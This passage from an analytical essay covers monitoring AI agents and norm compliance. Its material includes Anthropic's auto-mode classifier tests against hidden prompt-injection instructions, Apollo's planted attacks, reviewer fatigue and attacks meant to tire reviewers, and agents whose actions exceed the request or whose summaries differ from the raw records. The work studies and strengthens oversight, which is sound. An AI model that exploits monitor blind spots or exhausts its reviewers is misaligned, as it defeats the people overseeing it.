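If a monitor catches all 100 planted violations, its miss rate is probably below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 planted violations with no misses. If the monitor catches 60 of 100, its detection rate is probably between 50% and 69%. Testers can estimate the false-alarm rate in the same way by planting compliant cases.

The limit applies only to violations like those planted, and only if the trials are independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that illustrates both conditions. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs programs. In auto mode, the user no longer approves each action. Instead, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky ones) decides whether to block it. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would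 read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each and found that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode.

If the 720 attempts were independent, the success rate of such attacks would be below 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are probably very similar, and if each scenario counts only once, the upper limit is about 4%. The test is also weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so there was very little for it to catch.

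Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

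Anthropic also planted violations in front of people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following counts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
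|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 14% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Human review after the classifier would have caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

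The same counts can be used to test a method that estimates missed violations without planting any. The method needs two monitors and assumes that they miss violations independently. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused, or 96%. If it also blocked 96% of all violations, the 937 it blocked would imply a total of 978. The true total was 1,053, so the method would have accounted for only 35 of the 110 violations that both the classifier and the testers missed. It underestimates the total when the same cases are hard for both monitors, so a builder should treat its result as a minimum.

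Anthropic sells the product it tested. It gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this comparison, and without that rate nobody can calculate how likely a blocked command is to be dangerous.

### How people respond to prompts and alarms

Papers on norm monitoring mostly measure how many violations a monitor detects. In Criado's simulations, for example, nobody had to read the verdicts or act on them. Such papers don't show whether a correct report will lead to a correct decision, and recent research on coding agents gives reasons to doubt that it will.

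Many coding agents ask their users for permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request acts as an alarm, and nearly all are false alarms. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with the idea that false alarms reduce attention. Part of the drop may have another cause, because testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful with files they cared about.

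Data from ordinary use are consistent with users paying little attention to what they approve, but cannot prove it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and those approvals could all be correct if 97% of the actions are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Plans come up less often and affect more of the work, so people may read them more carefully, but they may also reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

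A monitor that sends more cases to a human can make the whole system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this with a model of a reviewer who tires, and the testers' figures show the same effect. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 reviewed and 5% after that. A reviewer who sees all 1,000 would catch about 0.6 dangerous actions on average. If the monitor passes on only 40 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer would catch about 1.4. Either result would be unacceptable where one dangerous action can do serious damage, so the monitor would have to block the worst actions itself.

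Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Whether better explanations help

An approval prompt can fail because it does not tell the user what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to approve running a setup script may not show what the script will do.

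Describing the action clearly may not be enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action without recommending approval. Yan compared three designs, and the reported results imply these rates:

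| Design | Share of the excess actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The user approves each action | 60% |
| A model reviews each action | 54% |
| The user sets standing rules: allow, ask or never | 40% |

People who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved most of the excess actions. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead under this design, a person had approved 133. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, so an approval was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment did not vary the wording of the prompts, so it cannot measure how much clear descriptions help.

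People can also miss problems when they actively examine an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained defects that caused no visible error. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution. An explanation would probably help most if it identified the missing evidence, because more detail about what the agent did might make users more confident without helping them find defects.

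### How users supervise coding agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions and found that users approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users.

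Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting give only limited support to this view. They interrupted most often to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Neither category shows how often users caught a forbidden action. The experienced users also chose to keep using the product, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

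Surveys suggest that people check an agent's output more carefully than its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code they review.

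In this survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than the others. This does not show that such knowledge makes people careless, because developers who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts. Lee and See report that some people's trust changes a great deal with a machine's performance, while other people's hardly changes. An operator therefore cannot count on users to adjust by themselves after the monitor reports a violation.

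An operator can watch for signs that supervision is weakening. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving the same share, and whether they disagree with the agent less often. Planting violations to see whether reviewers catch them is a more direct test, because a falling disagreement rate could also mean that the agent has improved.

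### What a report should contain

A report can prevent some of these mistakes by showing what the monitor was unable to check. This example covers one month in the smart home, with both sensor packages installed and the window sensor offline for two days:

| Norm | Times it applied | Violated | Fulfilled | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not open the window while the air conditioner is on | 40 | 3 | 31 | 6 |
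| Close the window by ten in the evening | 30 | 1 | 27 | 2 |
| Do not waste electricity | all month | not checked | not checked | not checked |

Without the last row, a reader might assume that the monitor covers every house rule. The report should also explain why cases are unknown. Six unknowns on the two days without a sensor suggest a fault, but if all six involve the same person, somebody may have found a gap.

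Below the table, the report should give the detection rate and false-alarm rate from the latest tests with planted violations, along with the number of trials and the types of violation tested. Without these figures, readers cannot judge how strongly an absence of reported violations suggests that the agents complied.

Each accusation should include the norm, the time, the readings that show the norm applied, and the reading that shows the agent took a forbidden action or did not take a required one. If the monitor deduced a fact, the report should list the observations and assumptions the monitor used. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw records because the two can differ, so a report should take its evidence from the raw records.

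Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to agents. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less sure about decisions and data use they could not see. The paper recommends that permission systems make clear whether an action is reversible, and separate what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. A monitor's report could make the same distinctions for each violation, since an open window, which can be closed again, calls for a very different response from a deleted file.

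The accused also need a way to contest a verdict. In the example with 2,000 agents, 95 of the 155 accused had complied. Suppose all 155 appeal, and the review clears 90% of the innocent and mistakenly clears 5% of the guilty. That leaves 57 guilty agents and about 10 innocent ones, so the share of correct accusations rises from 39% to 86%, while the detection rate falls only from 60% to 57%. The reviewer needs evidence besides the monitor's record, such as data from a second sensor or a witness's account, or the review will repeat the monitor's mistakes. The reviewer should also gain nothing from upholding the verdict.

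### Reputation scores

Agents can use a monitor's verdicts to decide whom to deal with. A simple reputation score is the share of definite verdicts that are favourable:

score = fulfilled / (fulfilled + violated)

How people treat unknown verdicts can reverse a ranking of agents by compliance. Suppose agents A and B each face a norm 100 times. A breaks it 10 times, and the monitor sees every violation. B breaks it 30 times, but the monitor observes only a random fifth of B's occasions, so it detects 6 violations on average. If people count unknown verdicts as compliance, B will usually rank as more compliant than A.

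| | Fulfilled | Violated | Unknown | Score, unknowns left out | Score, unknowns counted as fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| B | 14 | 6 | 80 | 70% | 94% |

Counting unknowns as compliance makes B look better than A and rewards agents for working where the monitor can't see them. Leaving the unknowns out gives the right answer here because the monitor observed a random fifth of B's occasions, regardless of whether B complied.

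A score that leaves out unknown verdicts underestimates compliance when violations are easier to establish than compliance. As calculated earlier, a monitor with an 80% chance of watching each of a prohibition's ten steps detects 80% of single violations but can confirm only 11% of compliant cases. An agent that complies on 950 of 1,000 occasions would get about 40 verdicts of "violated" and 102 of "fulfilled". Its score would be 102 / 142, or 72%, although it complies 95% of the time. Dividing each count by the chance of reaching that verdict corrects the error, giving 40 / 0.8 = 50 violations and 102 / 0.107, or about 950, fulfilments.

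If these chances are unknown, a sound monitor can still report a range. B's violation rate is between 6%, if all its unknown cases were compliant, and 86%, if none were. Other agents can conclude from such a wide range that the record is too incomplete to use.

Choosing whom to watch creates another bias. Suppose two agents both break a norm on 10% of occasions, and the monitor checks 50 occasions for the one it suspects and 5 for the other. On average, it will find 5 violations by the suspect and 0.5 by the other agent. If it then divides its checks in proportion to the violations found, the suspect will keep getting ten times as many checks, and its record will keep looking ten times as bad. Comparing violation rates instead of counts corrects this only if the monitor picks each agent's occasions at random, so a predictive monitor needs a separate set of random checks for its reputation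 scores.

New agents have no record. Lee and See point out that people often trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, a scoring system can start each new agent at the average score for similar agents and gradually give its own verdicts on that agent more weight than the average. This works only if agents cannot escape a bad record by rejoining under another name.

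### Whether monitoring discourages cooperation

Monitoring may make people less cooperative, so an owner could lose more in goodwill than they gain in forced compliance. The best-known experiment on this is *The Hidden Costs of Control*, by the economists Falk and Kosfeld (2006). One participant had 120 points and could give any number of them to another, who received double. Before the gift, the recipient could impose a small minimum. Most givers then gave less than they would have given freely. Those who reacted badly mostly described the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their freedom.

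The experiment tested something closer to regimentation than to monitoring, because a compulsory minimum makes very low gifts impossible. Monitoring can still signal distrust, particularly if it targets one person. Checking everyone at random, at the same announced rate, should reduce that signal, though the experiment did not test this. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that control can help as well as harm, because it can make an agent more willing or more effective.

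The risk that monitoring will reduce goodwill is serious when the norm is a bare minimum and the owner hopes for much more, as with volunteers who write encyclopedia articles. It matters less when the owner wants only what the norm requires, such as keeping a window shut. A program has no goodwill to lose unless its designer built in something similar, but the people who supply and configure it may have some. An owner can test for this effect by introducing monitoring in some randomly chosen groups first and comparing their contributions beyond what the norms require with those of the other groups.

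### Privacy

A monitor collects information even about people who have done nothing wrong. In the smart home, the air-conditioner package reveals when somebody adjusts the thermostat, and so when they are home. The deductions that let a monitor check more norms with fewer sensors also reveal more about people's private lives.

Collecting less data is part of the answer. If monitors check norms locally and report only events, no central record of the household's day needs to exist, and the monitors also send fewer messages. For some norms, a count of violations without names is enough.

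But collecting less makes the reports harder to verify. Anthropic studied its users with a tool that protects their privacy, and acknowledges that its staff could not check the classifications against the underlying data by hand. A person accused of a violation cannot check the verdict either if the monitor has kept nothing else. One compromise is to keep the detailed readings around each reported violation until the time for appeals has passed, and to show them only to the accused and the reviewer. The monitor can delete most of the other readings immediately and, with the household's consent, keep a small random sample so that someone can later look for violations it missed.
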